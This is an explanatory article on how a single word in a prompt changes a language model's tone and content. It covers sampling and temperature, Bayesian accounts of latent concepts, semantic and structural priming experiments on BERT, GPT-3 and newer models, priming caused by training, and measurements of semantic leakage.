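# How a single word in a prompt can shape the tone and content of a language model's output

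## How a language model continues a prompt

A language model is a computer program that takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and produces more text to follow it. If the prompt is "The miller has three sons," one natural continuation is "The eldest runs the shop and the other two moved to Leeds." If the prompt is instead "The miller hath three sons," a natural continuation is "And the youngest, whom all men called a fool, went forth to seek his fortune." (Both continuations are illustrations, not model output.) "Has" and "hath" mean the same thing, but the continuations differ in vocabulary, rhythm, the century they seem to come from, and what happens to the sons.

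Researchers have tested many cues, which are words or short phrases in a prompt whose effect is being studied. Some change the output a great deal, and some do almost nothing. Others seemed to have a large effect, but it disappeared when the test was repeated. These results are easier to judge with some knowledge of how a model produces text from a prompt and why one word can affect that process.

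### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A common word like "has" is typically one token, while a rarer one like "hath" may take two. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, often with a hundred thousand entries or more.

The network computes a score for every token on the list, based on the text it receives, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. The program then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities (sampling), adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

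A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks the next token. At temperature $T$, the program in effect raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Say three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 1 they keep those values. At 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token.

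A single output at temperature 0 is a poor guide to the size of a cue's effect. A cue that raises a word's probability from 5% to 40% doesn't change the token chosen at that step if another token is still at 45%, but a cue that raises it from 49% to 51%, past its only rival, does. Many samples at temperature 1 are a better guide, because their frequencies approach the model's own probabilities.

### One word and every later token

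Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the continuation. The chain rule of probability breaks the probability of the whole continuation into a product:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = p(y_1\mid x)\; p(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots p(y_n\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{n-1})$$

The prompt $x$ appears in every factor, so "hath" is still part of the input when the model computes the five-hundredth new token. The word can make a difference at any step, though the rule doesn't guarantee that it will. Because the factors are multiplied, a cue that makes each token of a 50-token continuation 10% more likely makes the whole continuation about 117 times as likely.

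A cue also acts indirectly, because each token the model generates joins the context from which it generates the next, as Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) explain in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*. If the model happens to generate "whom" after "The miller hath three sons", followed by "all men", the text now contains several old-fashioned turns of phrase, which makes another even more likely. If it happens to generate "in Leeds" instead, "hath" starts to look like a joke, and the text may carry on in modern English.

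It is tempting to conclude that this snowball makes cues stronger on average. At temperature 1, for a model whose probabilities are consistent with one another, it doesn't. Suppose 30% of all continuations of a prompt would turn out to be fairy tales. After the first token, some runs have a better than 30% chance of becoming one and others a worse chance, but the average over runs is still 30%. What the snowball does is make each run commit. One output, read by itself, therefore looks far more decided than the probabilities behind it were, which is a good reason to distrust a screenshot. (Temperatures below 1 upset the balance, and tend to favour whatever was already likelier.)

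### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Everything so far describes a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Developers usually train a base model further to follow requests and behave as an assistant. Nearly every chat product runs on a model trained this way, called an instruction-tuned model. It still writes one token at a time, and the chain rule still holds, but its output takes the form of a reply. Whoever deploys the model can also put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's messages. A base model that receives the line about the miller will most likely continue the story. An instruction-tuned model may do the same, or it may ask what the user would like to know about the miller.

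A result from one kind of model therefore doesn't necessarily hold for the other, and the defaults that the same cue acts on can be quite different in each.

### Why one word brings others with it

Changing one word in a prompt often affects much more than the words next to it, because people who write a word like "hath" tend to use many other features that go with it. Linguists use the term "register" for a set of features that tend to occur together in one kind of text, such as a legal contract or a fairy tale.

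The standard method for identifying registers by counting linguistic features goes back to the linguist Douglas Biber, who recounts its origins in *Multi-Dimensional analysis* (Biber, 2014). Earlier linguists had argued that individual markers of style are misleading in isolation, and that researchers should study which markers occur together. In 1960 the psychologist John Carroll counted 39 features in 150 prose passages of 300 words each. Carroll then found six groupings using factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies measurements that rise and fall together. Biber automated the counting, and in his 1988 book he applied the method to 67 grammatical and lexical features of English.

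The groupings are not obvious in advance. In nearly every language that researchers have analysed this way, the first grouping to emerge separates an "oral" style, which relies on pronouns, verbs, adverbs and many dependent clauses, from a "literate" style, which relies on nouns and their modifiers. Writers who use many pronouns also tend to use many dependent clauses, though no rule of grammar requires it. Other groupings are typical of a particular kind of text. In Brazilian Portuguese, for example, imperative verbs, present subjunctives and dropped subject pronouns occur together, especially in recipes.

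These regularities are very useful for predicting text. An imperative at the start of a document is evidence that more will follow and that the document contains a list of ingredients. A model that has learned which features usually appear together can see one of them in a prompt and produce the others.

*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a paper on collections of English and Czech texts that models continued from human openings, summarises a comparison based on Biber's dimensions. Base models generally matched the human genres better than instruction-tuned models did, and models did better in English than in Czech. Each model differed from human style in its own way overall and had additional differences in particular genres, so there was no single "AI language". *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also used Biber's dimensions and found that all the models it tested wrote spoken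 conversation in a less involved, more informational style than people do. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared two generations of models with human news writing. It found that the 2025 instruction-tuned models used a narrower range of words and grammatical constructions than either the older models or the journalists, even though their sentences were longer.

None of these papers tested single words, but they suggest that an instruction-tuned model has a fairly strong default style, which a cue has to overcome before the model writes in another register.

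Besides register, which concerns the form of a text, words also bring subject matter with them. Frame semantics is the classic account of this. In *Frame Semantics*, Fillmore (1982) defined a frame as a system of concepts so connected that understanding any one of them requires understanding the structure they all belong to. When a text introduces one of the concepts, he wrote, "all of the others are automatically made available." Petruck's 1996 handbook article, also titled *Frame Semantics*, gives the example of "buy", "sell", "pay" and "cost", which all evoke a scene with a buyer, a seller, goods and money, but emphasize different parts of it. "Alimony" refers to a sum of money, but understanding the word requires the concepts of a marriage, a divorce and an agreement to make regular payments.

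Her most relevant example compares "land" and "ground", which both name the dry surface of the earth. A reader who learns that a traveller spent a few hours "on land" infers a break in a sea voyage, while "on the ground" leads the reader to infer a break in a flight. Neither sentence mentions a ship or an aeroplane.

Fillmore and Petruck were writing about people, who understand "alimony" partly because they know about divorces. A language model has only text to learn from, but people wrote that text with the frames in mind, so passages that contain "a few hours on land" also tend to mention harbours and crews. A model can learn this connection by predicting text, even if it lacks other knowledge that people have.

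### Putting numbers on it

All this fits in one formula. Let $c$ stand for a latent concept, meaning an unstated property of a text, such as its genre, topic or speaker, that governs how the text continues. Then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(y\mid x,c)\;p(c\mid x)$$

The term $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the text is of kind $c$, given the prompt $x$. The term $p(y\mid x,c)$ is the probability of the continuation $y$, given the prompt and that kind of text. The formula multiplies the two probabilities for each kind of text and adds up the results.

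*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) suggests why a network trained to predict the next word would behave like this. Short biographies typically go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A program will better predict what follows "Albert Einstein was" if it has identified the document as a biography, so training on whole documents rewards that identification. Xie and colleagues treated training text as a collection of documents, each generated from one hidden concept. They proved that a model which fits such text perfectly will, after enough examples in its prompt, settle on the concept the examples share.

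The proof requires the concept to be distinguishable, meaning that the information in each example that separates it from every rival concept must exceed the error that arises because a prompt full of examples doesn't look like an ordinary document. The result gives a reason to expect commercial models to follow something like the formula, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the setting is idealised and the experiments used a small artificial dataset.

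Now back to the miller. Suppose there are only two kinds of text, archaic tales and everything else. The figures that follow are chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured. Before the cue, the probability that the text is an archaic tale is 0.02, and the probability that it is anything else is 0.98. "Hath" turns up at a given position with probability 0.001 in archaic tales and 0.000001 elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a tale once "hath" has appeared is

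$$\frac{0.02\times 0.001}{0.02\times 0.001+0.98\times 0.000001}\approx 0.95$$

Next, suppose that a continuation has a solemn tone with probability 0.8 if the text is an archaic tale and 0.05 if it is not. Before the cue, the formula gives a solemn tone a probability of 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.065. After the cue, the probability is about 0.765. The word "hath" has made a solemn tone nearly twelve times more likely, though it is not itself a solemn word and no one asked for that tone.

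Most words have nothing like this power. What counts is the likelihood ratio, that is, how many times commoner the word is in one kind of text than in the other. For "hath" the ratio is 1,000. With all the other figures unchanged, different ratios give these results:

| Times commoner in archaic tales | Probability of an archaic tale | Probability of a solemn tone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 0.02 | 0.065 |
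| 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.765 |

A word that is twice as common in archaic tales, as "forest" might be, only raises the probability of a solemn tone from 0.065 to 0.08, and an experimenter would need a lot of samples to detect the difference. Several weak words can have a larger effect together. Five of them, each twice as common in tales and each counting as separate evidence, have a joint ratio of 32, which raises the probability to about 0.35.

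A word's effect depends as much on the starting probability as on the ratio. Adding "hath" to the end of a full page of Grimm, where the probability of an archaic tale is already 0.95, raises the chance of a solemn tone from 0.76 to 0.80. Adding it to the middle of a software manual, where the probability of a tale is one in 100,000, raises that chance from 0.050 to 0.057. The same word with the same ratio has a large effect only when the prompt leaves the kind of text uncertain. Short prompts usually do, and demonstrations of dramatic one-word effects tend to use them.

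In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) use this arithmetic to model real networks. The odds of a concept are its probability divided by the probability of its absence. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, so on a logarithmic scale the contributions of separate pieces of evidence add up. A steering vector, a direction that researchers add to the network's internal activations, shifts the starting odds. As the log odds rise steadily, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, flat near 0 and 1 and steep around one half. A small change in the prompt can therefore change the behaviour sharply if the odds were already nearly even.

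The main test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers filled its prompt with up to 128 question-and-answer examples in the voice of a character, such as a psychopath, and measured how often the model's next answer matched that character. The fitted curve's predictions for data not used in the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. However, this result comes from yes-or-no answers after a long run of consistent examples, and applying the same curve to one word in a free-form prompt is an extrapolation.

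A network might average over kinds of text, as the sum in the formula requires, or it might pick the most likely kind and continue as if that were certain. In the miller example, averaging makes the probability of a solemn tone rise gradually down the table. With picking, it stays at 0.05 until the likelihood ratio passes 49, where the two kinds of text become equally probable, and then jumps to 0.8. Bigelow and colleagues argued for picking in a 2023 paper. They showed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a series of coin flips that repeated a simple pattern and asked whether a random process had produced it. As the series grew, the model switched abruptly from a confident "random" to a confident "non-random". But in the 2026 paper, the S-curve alone produces abrupt switches without a picking step, so such switches aren't enough to show that a network picks.

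### Two accounts of what a cue does

The miller example depends on the inference account, in which a cue works as evidence. "Hath" indicates what kind of text this is, and the model continues that kind of text. In the rival association account, which is simpler, a word makes related words more likely, whether or not it is relevant to the text, because the network has learned that they go together.

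The inference and association accounts predict much the same thing for "hath", so more experiments with "hath" and similar words won't decide between them. Their predictions differ when the cue is irrelevant, as in the prompt "My neighbour Mr Frost would like a soup recipe." A surname carries practically no information about which soup a person wants, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the inference account predicts that chilled soups will be no more common in the output than they would be for a Mr Firth. The association account predicts that "Frost" will still raise the probability of "cold", "winter" and "chilled", making chilled soups such as gazpacho more common.

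A defender of the inference account could reply that names often match the story in comic fiction and children's books, where a Mr Frost may well eat cold soup. The model may be giving some weight to the possibility that the prompt comes from such a book. The mixture formula can't rule this out, because it can fit any behaviour if we have enough freedom to invent latent concepts. Testing the inference account therefore requires a standard from outside the model, and the obvious one is what people write after the same prompt. If the name affects the model's output but not what people write, then evidence about human text would not justify its effect on the model.

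The accounts also differ on how far an effect should spread. On the inference account, "hath" is evidence of an archaic tale, so it should also bring in features unrelated to its meaning, such as longer sentences and a youngest son who turns out well. On the association account, it should make words that often appear with it, such as "thou" and "doth", more likely without changing the plot. If the prompt's writer goes on to explain that "hath" was a typing error, most of the effect should disappear on the inference account, because the word no longer indicates anything about the text, but much of it should survive on the association account, because the word is still there.

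## Priming experiments: does one word make related words more likely?

Psychologists tested an idea much like the association account on people decades before language models existed. They study priming, in which a person responds to a word differently because a related word came just before it. Since about 2019, researchers have adapted these experiments for language models, using both single words and sentence structures.

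### Priming in people

The standard experiment is the lexical decision task, which goes back to a 1971 paper by the psychologists David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt. *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3* (Digutsch and Kosinski, 2023) describes its usual form. A participant sees one word, the prime, and then a string of letters, the target, and decides as quickly as possible whether the target is a real word. The prime might be "lemon", and the target either "lime" or the non-word "leton". People recognise "lime" sooner after "lemon" than after "dog", although the prime doesn't indicate whether the target is a word.

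In 1975 Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus proposed spreading activation, which became the best-known explanation. It treats memory as a network that links related concepts. Reading "lemon" activates the concept of a lemon, and the activation spreads along the links to neighbours such as "lime" and "sour" before it fades. Until then, a person recognises "lime" faster.

The semantic priming effect is dependable but small. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) analysed data from 25,163 participants in 19 languages, under a protocol the journal had accepted in advance. The stimuli were 1,000 word pairs matched across 31 languages and dialects, according to Buchanan (2024) in *Priming is consistent but different across languages*. People responded faster to target words after related primes, though the size of the effect varied by language. "Priming" also refers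 to claims that single words can change how people act, which have held up much worse when retested.

Digutsch and Kosinski reanalysed response times from 768 students, collected earlier for the Semantic Priming Project. They sorted the primes into close associates of the target, weaker associates and unrelated words. The type of prime explained 3.12% of the variation in response times between word pairs.

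### From response times to probabilities

Experimenters can measure priming in a language model from the probabilities it assigns to words, but not from its speed, because it does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. They put a related word in front of a sentence, then an unrelated word in front of the same sentence, and compare the probability of the target word in the two cases. The unrelated word serves as a control, because any stray word at the start of a sentence may disturb the prediction.

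Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, ran this test on BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it. One of their examples is "I want to become a ___", with "pilot" as the target and either "airplane." or "table." in front. They measured priming as

$$F=\log_2\frac{p(\text{target}\mid\text{related prime, sentence})}{p(\text{target}\mid\text{unrelated prime, sentence})}$$

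An $F$ of 0 means the two primes have the same effect. An $F$ of 1 means the target is twice as likely after the related prime, and a negative $F$ means it is less likely.

The researchers took 2,112 word sets from the Semantic Priming Project, each with a target, a related prime and an unrelated prime, and tested each target in eleven sentences. One sentence was neutral ("the last word of this sentence is ___"). The other ten came from short stories and varied in how tightly they constrained the missing word, measured by the probability BERT gave to its most likely word. "He lost the ___ yesterday" is loose because many words fit, while "She opened the door using a ___" is tight.

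Related words primed BERT most strongly in the neutral sentence, and the effect shrank steadily as the sentences left fewer plausible words for BERT to predict. The effect was largest for synonyms, opposites and members of the same category.

This looks like the miller example, in which "hath" does little on a page that is already clearly a fairy tale, but the association account predicts the same pattern. Suppose a prime multiplies the odds of the target by 4, for whatever reason. A target with a probability of 0.01 rises to 0.039, which gives an $F$ of almost 2. A target with a probability of 0.78 rises to 0.93, and $F$ is only 0.26. $F$ shrinks largely because of how odds convert to probabilities, so the shrinkage is weak evidence about why the prime has an effect.

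That arithmetic can't explain the cases in which a related prime made the target less likely. With "meteorite." in front of "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", the larger of two BERT models gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78. With "pork." in front, "eggs" was the most likely word at 0.20, and "bacon" was no longer in the top five, so its probability was about 0.03 or lower. The simplest form of the association account predicts that "pork" should make "bacon" more likely.

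In another sentence, about a young artist who spent hours a day on something, the target was "painting" and the related prime was "drawing". The related prime raised the probability of "drawing" itself to 0.88, from 0.06 after an unrelated prime.

Misra and colleagues called these cases distraction. They counted their results again under a stricter rule, which also required a related prime to make the target more likely than it was with no prime. Under this rule, in the most constraining sentences (levels eight to ten of ten), single-word primes helped the smaller BERT in at most 49% of cases.

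### When the prime replaces the answer

In an earlier experiment on facts, BERT also repeated the prime. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, took fill-in-the-blank questions that BERT answered correctly, such as "Birds can ___", and put a wrong answer and a question mark in front. For "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT's most likely word changed from "fly" to "talk". For "Microsoft? Lexus is owned by ___", it changed from "Toyota" to "Microsoft".

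The researchers chose the misleading word in several ways. The table gives the percentage of previously correct answers that BERT lost in three sets of questions, with examples for "Munich is located in ___".

| Word in front | Example | Wikidata facts (7,034) | Birthplaces (386) | Common-sense facts (146) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Dinosaurs? | 22.1 | 11.7 | 52.1 |
| Right answer to another question of the same kind | Somalia? | 48.3 | 44.7 | 59.6 |
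| Wrong answer that BERT already ranked highly | Prussia? | 59.9 | 99.5 | 82.9 |
| The same, then 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? | 41.2 | 98.4 | 70.6 |

The third row, the paper's main result, shows a large effect, but the misleading words were very selectively chosen. BERT already gave each one a fairly high probability, so a modest increase could make it the top prediction. In the common-sense set, a random word was enough to cause more than half of the loss, so that part of the loss was not due to the misleading word being a tempting answer.

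Kassner and Schütze assumed that a person would ignore the extra word. That is plausible for someone answering a quiz, but BERT was trained to restore missing words in ordinary text, where a one-word question often comes just before a sentence that uses the same word. "Talk? Birds can talk" therefore reads acceptably. On the inference account, the failure may be partly due to how the question was posed. BERT still got some answers right despite the extra word, completing "Secular? Quran is a ___ text" with "religious", and "Pigeon? A beagle is a type of ___" with "dog", though only just.

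### Comparing GPT-3 with people

Digutsch and Kosinski wanted a closer comparison with human data and used a different measure, cosine similarity. They used an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family to turn each word in 6,646 pairs from the Semantic Priming Project into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the word's meaning. The more alike two embeddings are, the closer their cosine similarity is to 1. "Lime" and "lemon" scored 0.35, and "tourist" and "lemon" scored −0.03.

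The type of prime explained 29.22% of the variation in these scores, compared with 3.12% for human response times. These percentages don't show how much more easily GPT-3 is primed than a student, because similarity scores are, according to the paper, free of the fatigue and inattention that blur response times. More importantly, the model processed each word separately, so no prime came before any target, and the score for a pair is the same in either order. The result describes which words the model represents as similar, but not what it would write after one of them.

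Opposites, synonyms and members of the same category scored high, as they had in the BERT experiment. Pairs that form a phrase, such as "mountain" and "top", scored near the bottom, even though "top" is a very natural word to write after "mountain".

Digutsch and Kosinski considered using next-word probabilities but rejected them because punctuation changed them so much. The log probability of "race" was −10.27 after "car" and a space, −9.29 after "car" and a comma, and −6.52 after "car" and a hyphen. If these are natural logarithms, the hyphen made "race" about 40 times as likely as the space did. This sensitivity was a problem for studying semantic memory, but it may be the paper's most striking result for anyone interested in small cues.

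BERT and GPT-3 are old models, and these figures may not hold for current ones. The more recent evidence comes mainly from experiments on grammar.

### Priming a sentence structure

English speakers can describe giving with a prepositional object ("the woman gave the book to the man") or a double object ("the woman gave the man the book"), with nearly the same meaning. People who have just encountered one of these structures are more likely to use it in their next sentence, even if that sentence is about something else. Psychologists call this structural priming, and Kathryn Bock demonstrated it in 1986. It matters here because sentence structure is part of a text's style, and two sentences can share a structure without sharing a noun or a verb.

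In 2022 Arabella Sinclair and colleagues tested language models on such pairs. A model showed priming if it gave a double-object sentence a higher probability after another double-object sentence than after a sentence with the other structure. The effect was weak when the two sentences had unrelated content and stronger when their content overlapped. But a model generating text isn't limited to these two structures. Given "The student sent the", it may well continue with "letter yesterday", which uses neither.

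Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, therefore had models write the rest of the sentence. They used seven base models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, from the Phi, Gemma, EuroLLM and Qwen families. Each model received a priming sentence and then the start of a new one, and a classifier program labelled the structure of the result. Averaging the paper's figures over the seven models gives these rates:

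| What came before the unfinished sentence | Completed with a prepositional object | Completed with a double object |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A sentence with neither structure | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| A sentence with the other structure | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| A sentence with the same structure, unrelated content | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| A sentence with the same structure, sharing a noun | 33.3% | 21.2% |

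Prepositional completions tripled, from 9.1% to 27.3%, after an unrelated sentence with the same structure. A double-object sentence, which has a different structure, also raised the rate, to 19.9%, so most of the rise isn't due to grammar. Both the double-object sentence and the completion describe somebody transferring something to somebody else. This looks like an effect of Fillmore's frames, in which one part of a scene makes the other parts available.

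The structure itself adds about 7 percentage points for prepositional objects and doubles the rate for double objects. Both effects are small, ranging from 0.09 to 0.28 across the models on Cohen's *h*, a scale for differences between percentages on which 0.2 counts as small. The relative increase is larger for the rarer structure, as in experiments with people.

The most surprising result is in the last row of the table. Double-object completions rose from 9.0% to 21.2% when the unfinished sentence reused a noun from the priming sentence ("...gave a toy to a man. The man sent the"). Pucci and colleagues call this condition coherence, because the second sentence continues the story of the first. But the second sentence also repeats a word, and repetition alone is known to strengthen structural priming. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

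They also found that completions which copied the priming sentence's structure resembled it more in other ways. When the content was unrelated, the difference in shared words had an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.83 to 1.14, where 0.8 counts as large. The difference in similarity of meaning, on one of their measures, had an effect size of 0.44 to 0.70.

Some of the word overlap comes from the structure itself. A prepositional completion needs a preposition, typically "to", and if the priming sentence contains the same one, the measure counts it as a shared word. Double-object completions don't need a preposition, but they still shared more words with their primes than other completions did. Their similarity in meaning was less consistent when the content was unrelated. There is evidence that wording, meaning and structure tend to carry over together, but Pucci and colleagues note that they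 haven't shown that one causes another.

Another weakness is that the classifier mislabeled some completions. It agreed with human annotators on 86% to 90% of completions, but most completions had neither structure and were easy to label. The annotators agreed with only half of its prepositional labels for EuroLLM-1.7B. These errors make the percentages in the table approximate, and they could distort the comparisons if they were more common after some primes than others.

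The researchers repeated the analysis on 2,700 hand-labelled completions from three of the models. The effects were mostly in the same direction as in the main analysis but much less certain. With unrelated content, the increase over having no prime was statistically reliable only for prepositional objects in one model. The benefit of a shared noun was reliable for double objects in two of the three models. The sample was small, so these results don't refute the main analysis, but that analysis depends heavily on an imperfect classifier.

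### Priming by training

In all these experiments on text, the prime is in the prompt, and deleting it removes the effect. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) use "priming" for a more lasting effect. They trained a model on one odd text and then asked it about other things.

One of the researchers' texts makes several strange claims about hurricanes and ends by saying that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water ("often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion"). Training had changed the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, so the word appeared even though the text was no longer in the prompt.

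Sun and colleagues did this separately for each of 1,320 texts, built around twelve keywords from four themes: colours, places, jobs and foods. In the main experiments, they included the text as one of the eight in each training batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They then took prompts on the same theme, divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, and averaged these ratios to get the priming score. A word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 but may still be too rare to notice in the output. However, the researchers also sampled output and found that the keyword appeared more often.

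The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its text before training. When that probability was below about one in a thousand, training on the text caused priming, and above that level there was very little. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, all small or old by current standards. The relationship was clear after a model had seen the text just three times, once every 20 batches.

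To test whether surprise causes priming, the researchers rewrote the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, keeping the content the same but leading up to the keyword gradually. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, which supports a causal link. Why surprise matters is still unknown. A model may have to change more to memorise a surprising word, but memorisation and priming increased together during the first steps of training only in PaLM 2.

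Sun and colleagues also put the same 1,320 texts into a prompt, without training the model on them, and followed them with the same test questions. The link between surprise and priming was much weaker, although it partly remained for some keywords, such as "electrician". This result concerns how well surprise predicts priming, so it doesn't establish that a text causes less priming in a prompt than in training. The prompt also described the text as a strange but true story from which "numerous strange consequences can be drawn", which comes close to asking the model to use the odd keyword again.

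The two kinds of priming seem to follow different rules. If an unexpected word keeps appearing in a model's output, deleting the suspected cue from the prompt will stop one kind but not the other.

### One name for different processes

Priming in language models clearly differs from priming in people in one respect. According to the spreading-activation theory, a prime affects a person because it leaves a trace that hasn't yet faded. BERT, GPT-3 and nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network built around an operation called attention. For each position in the text, attention takes a weighted mix of the numbers the network has computed for the other tokens it can see, however far away they are. The prime therefore remains fully available, and it loses influence only if the network gives it less weight, for example because other words are more useful.

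This explains why BERT still lost 41% of its answers on the largest set when Kassner and Schütze put 20 sentences between the misleading word and the question. Those sentences reduced the loss from 60%, but a prime's influence doesn't have to fade with time. It also means that a prime can become more influential later, if the text reaches a point where it is relevant.

Some recent studies simulate spreading activation in a network built from a language model's answers, which doesn't measure how the model itself responds to a prime. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) asked models what words came to mind in response to other words, joined the answers into a network and simulated activation spreading through it. In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026), they did the same with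 Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to study gender stereotypes.

Fading activation may not fully explain priming, even in people. *Strong Prediction* looked at the N400, an electrical response in the brain that varies with how well a word fits what came before. GPT-3's next-word probabilities accounted for the size of the N400 better than measures of how similar the word was to its context. This suggests that the brain's response to a related word may depend partly on whether the person expected it, which is closer to the inference account than to simple association.

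Like "hath", most primes in the word experiments can't distinguish between the two accounts in models, because a related prime is usually also relevant. For example, a text that starts with "airplane" probably is about flying. The exceptions, such as "pork" lowering the probability of "bacon", show that relatedness alone doesn't determine the direction of the effect. A cleaner test needs an irrelevant prime, such as the surname Frost in a request for soup.

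## An irrelevant word that shapes the answer

In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a". The model answered "school bus driver", although a taste for yellow has almost no bearing on anyone's job. It completed "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves". In a completion about a man named Ocean, Meta's Llama 2 70B wrote that his friend lives in a houseboat.

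The researchers called this semantic leakage, in which the meaning of a word in the prompt influences a part of the output where that word is irrelevant. The association account predicts this effect, while the inference account doesn't, at least in its simple form. But one answer is weak evidence, because many people drive school buses and GPT-4o might have written the same thing without the word "yellow".

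### Measuring leakage

Gonen and colleagues therefore wrote 109 test prompts by hand, with cues such as colours, animals, foods, songs and occupations, and paired each one with a control prompt that lacks the cue. The control for the koala prompt is "His favorite food is". They tested 13 models, three from OpenAI and ten from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They ran the prompts at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, ten times each where possible.

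A program then compared both outputs with the cue. A pair scored 1 if the test output was closer in meaning to the cue, 0 if the control output was closer, and 0.5 if they tied. The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage. If the cue has no influence, either output is equally likely to be closer, so the rate should be 50%.

The researchers measured closeness in three ways. BERTScore compares two texts token by token, while SentenceBERT and an OpenAI model each turn a whole text into an embedding and compare the embeddings by cosine similarity. The table gives the Leak-Rates over all four temperatures, with the Llama models averaged into two groups.

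| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 70.4 | 85.0 |
| Five Llama base models | 70.1 | 65.4 | 74.6 |
| The same five after instruction tuning | 74.8 | 68.7 | 78.6 |

Every model scored above 50 on every measure. Each instruction-tuned Llama model also scored higher than its base model on all three, although for Llama 2 13B the SentenceBERT difference was only 0.1 points. Gonen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning may reward leaking answers because they are less generic and seem to contain more information. Instruction-tuned models also tend to vary less from run to run, so their rates may be higher because less noise pulls them towards 50.

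Llama models leaked most at temperature 0 and generally less as the temperature rose. This is expected if the cue mainly affects the most likely words, because a high temperature makes the model choose more words that have little to do with the cue. The OpenAI models showed no clear trend, but the researchers weren't sure the temperature setting worked normally in these models, since they still gave different outputs on repeated calls at temperature 0.

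The effect also appeared in longer outputs. When asked for a story about a child named Coral, GPT-4o set it in a coastal town and filled it with shells, crabs and dolphins. The Leak-Rates for 23 such names were 78.7, 60.9 and 76.1 on the three measures. GPT-4o also suggested blueberry pancakes when asked for a recipe to cook in a blue pan, and chicken alfredo for a white pan. Recipes for red pans included more tomatoes, peppers and paprika. The pan results closely resemble the example of Mr Frost and his soup, though the test covered only five colours with ten recipes each.

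With help from native speakers, the researchers also translated the prompts into Hebrew and Chinese, and made mixed prompts with the cue in one of those languages and the rest in English. In their examples, a mention of koalas leads to eucalyptus in all four versions. By human judgement, GPT-4o's Leak-Rates ranged from 70.6 to 78.4. The Hebrew word for "koala" probably doesn't often appear next to the English word "eucalyptus" in training text, so the connection seems to depend on meaning, and not just on which words appear side by side.

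### What a Leak-Rate means

A Leak-Rate of 76.9 doesn't mean that 76.9% of outputs leak. Suppose that a share $s$ of the outputs leaks and that the rest split evenly, because the cue has no effect on them. The Leak-Rate $L$ is then

$$L=s+\frac{1-s}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=2L-1$$

GPT-4o's three scores on the same prompts, 76.9, 70.4 and 85.0, imply that about 54%, 41% and 70% of its outputs leak, respectively. The gap is even wider for GPT-4, with 22% by SentenceBERT and 69% by OpenAI's embeddings. In Chinese, GPT-4o scored 80.8 by OpenAI's embeddings but 48.9 by SentenceBERT, a score that implies no leakage. The researchers believe SentenceBERT learned mainly from English.

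Even these shares don't count the outputs that a reader would notice, because the rate records only which output is closer to the cue, not by how much. If the control output is "teacher" and the test output is "gardener", and "gardener" is very slightly closer to "yellow", the pair scores 1, the same as it would for "school bus driver". A cue that moved every output imperceptibly closer to itself would therefore score 100%, while one that produced a ridiculous answer one time in ten and otherwise had no effect would score 55%.

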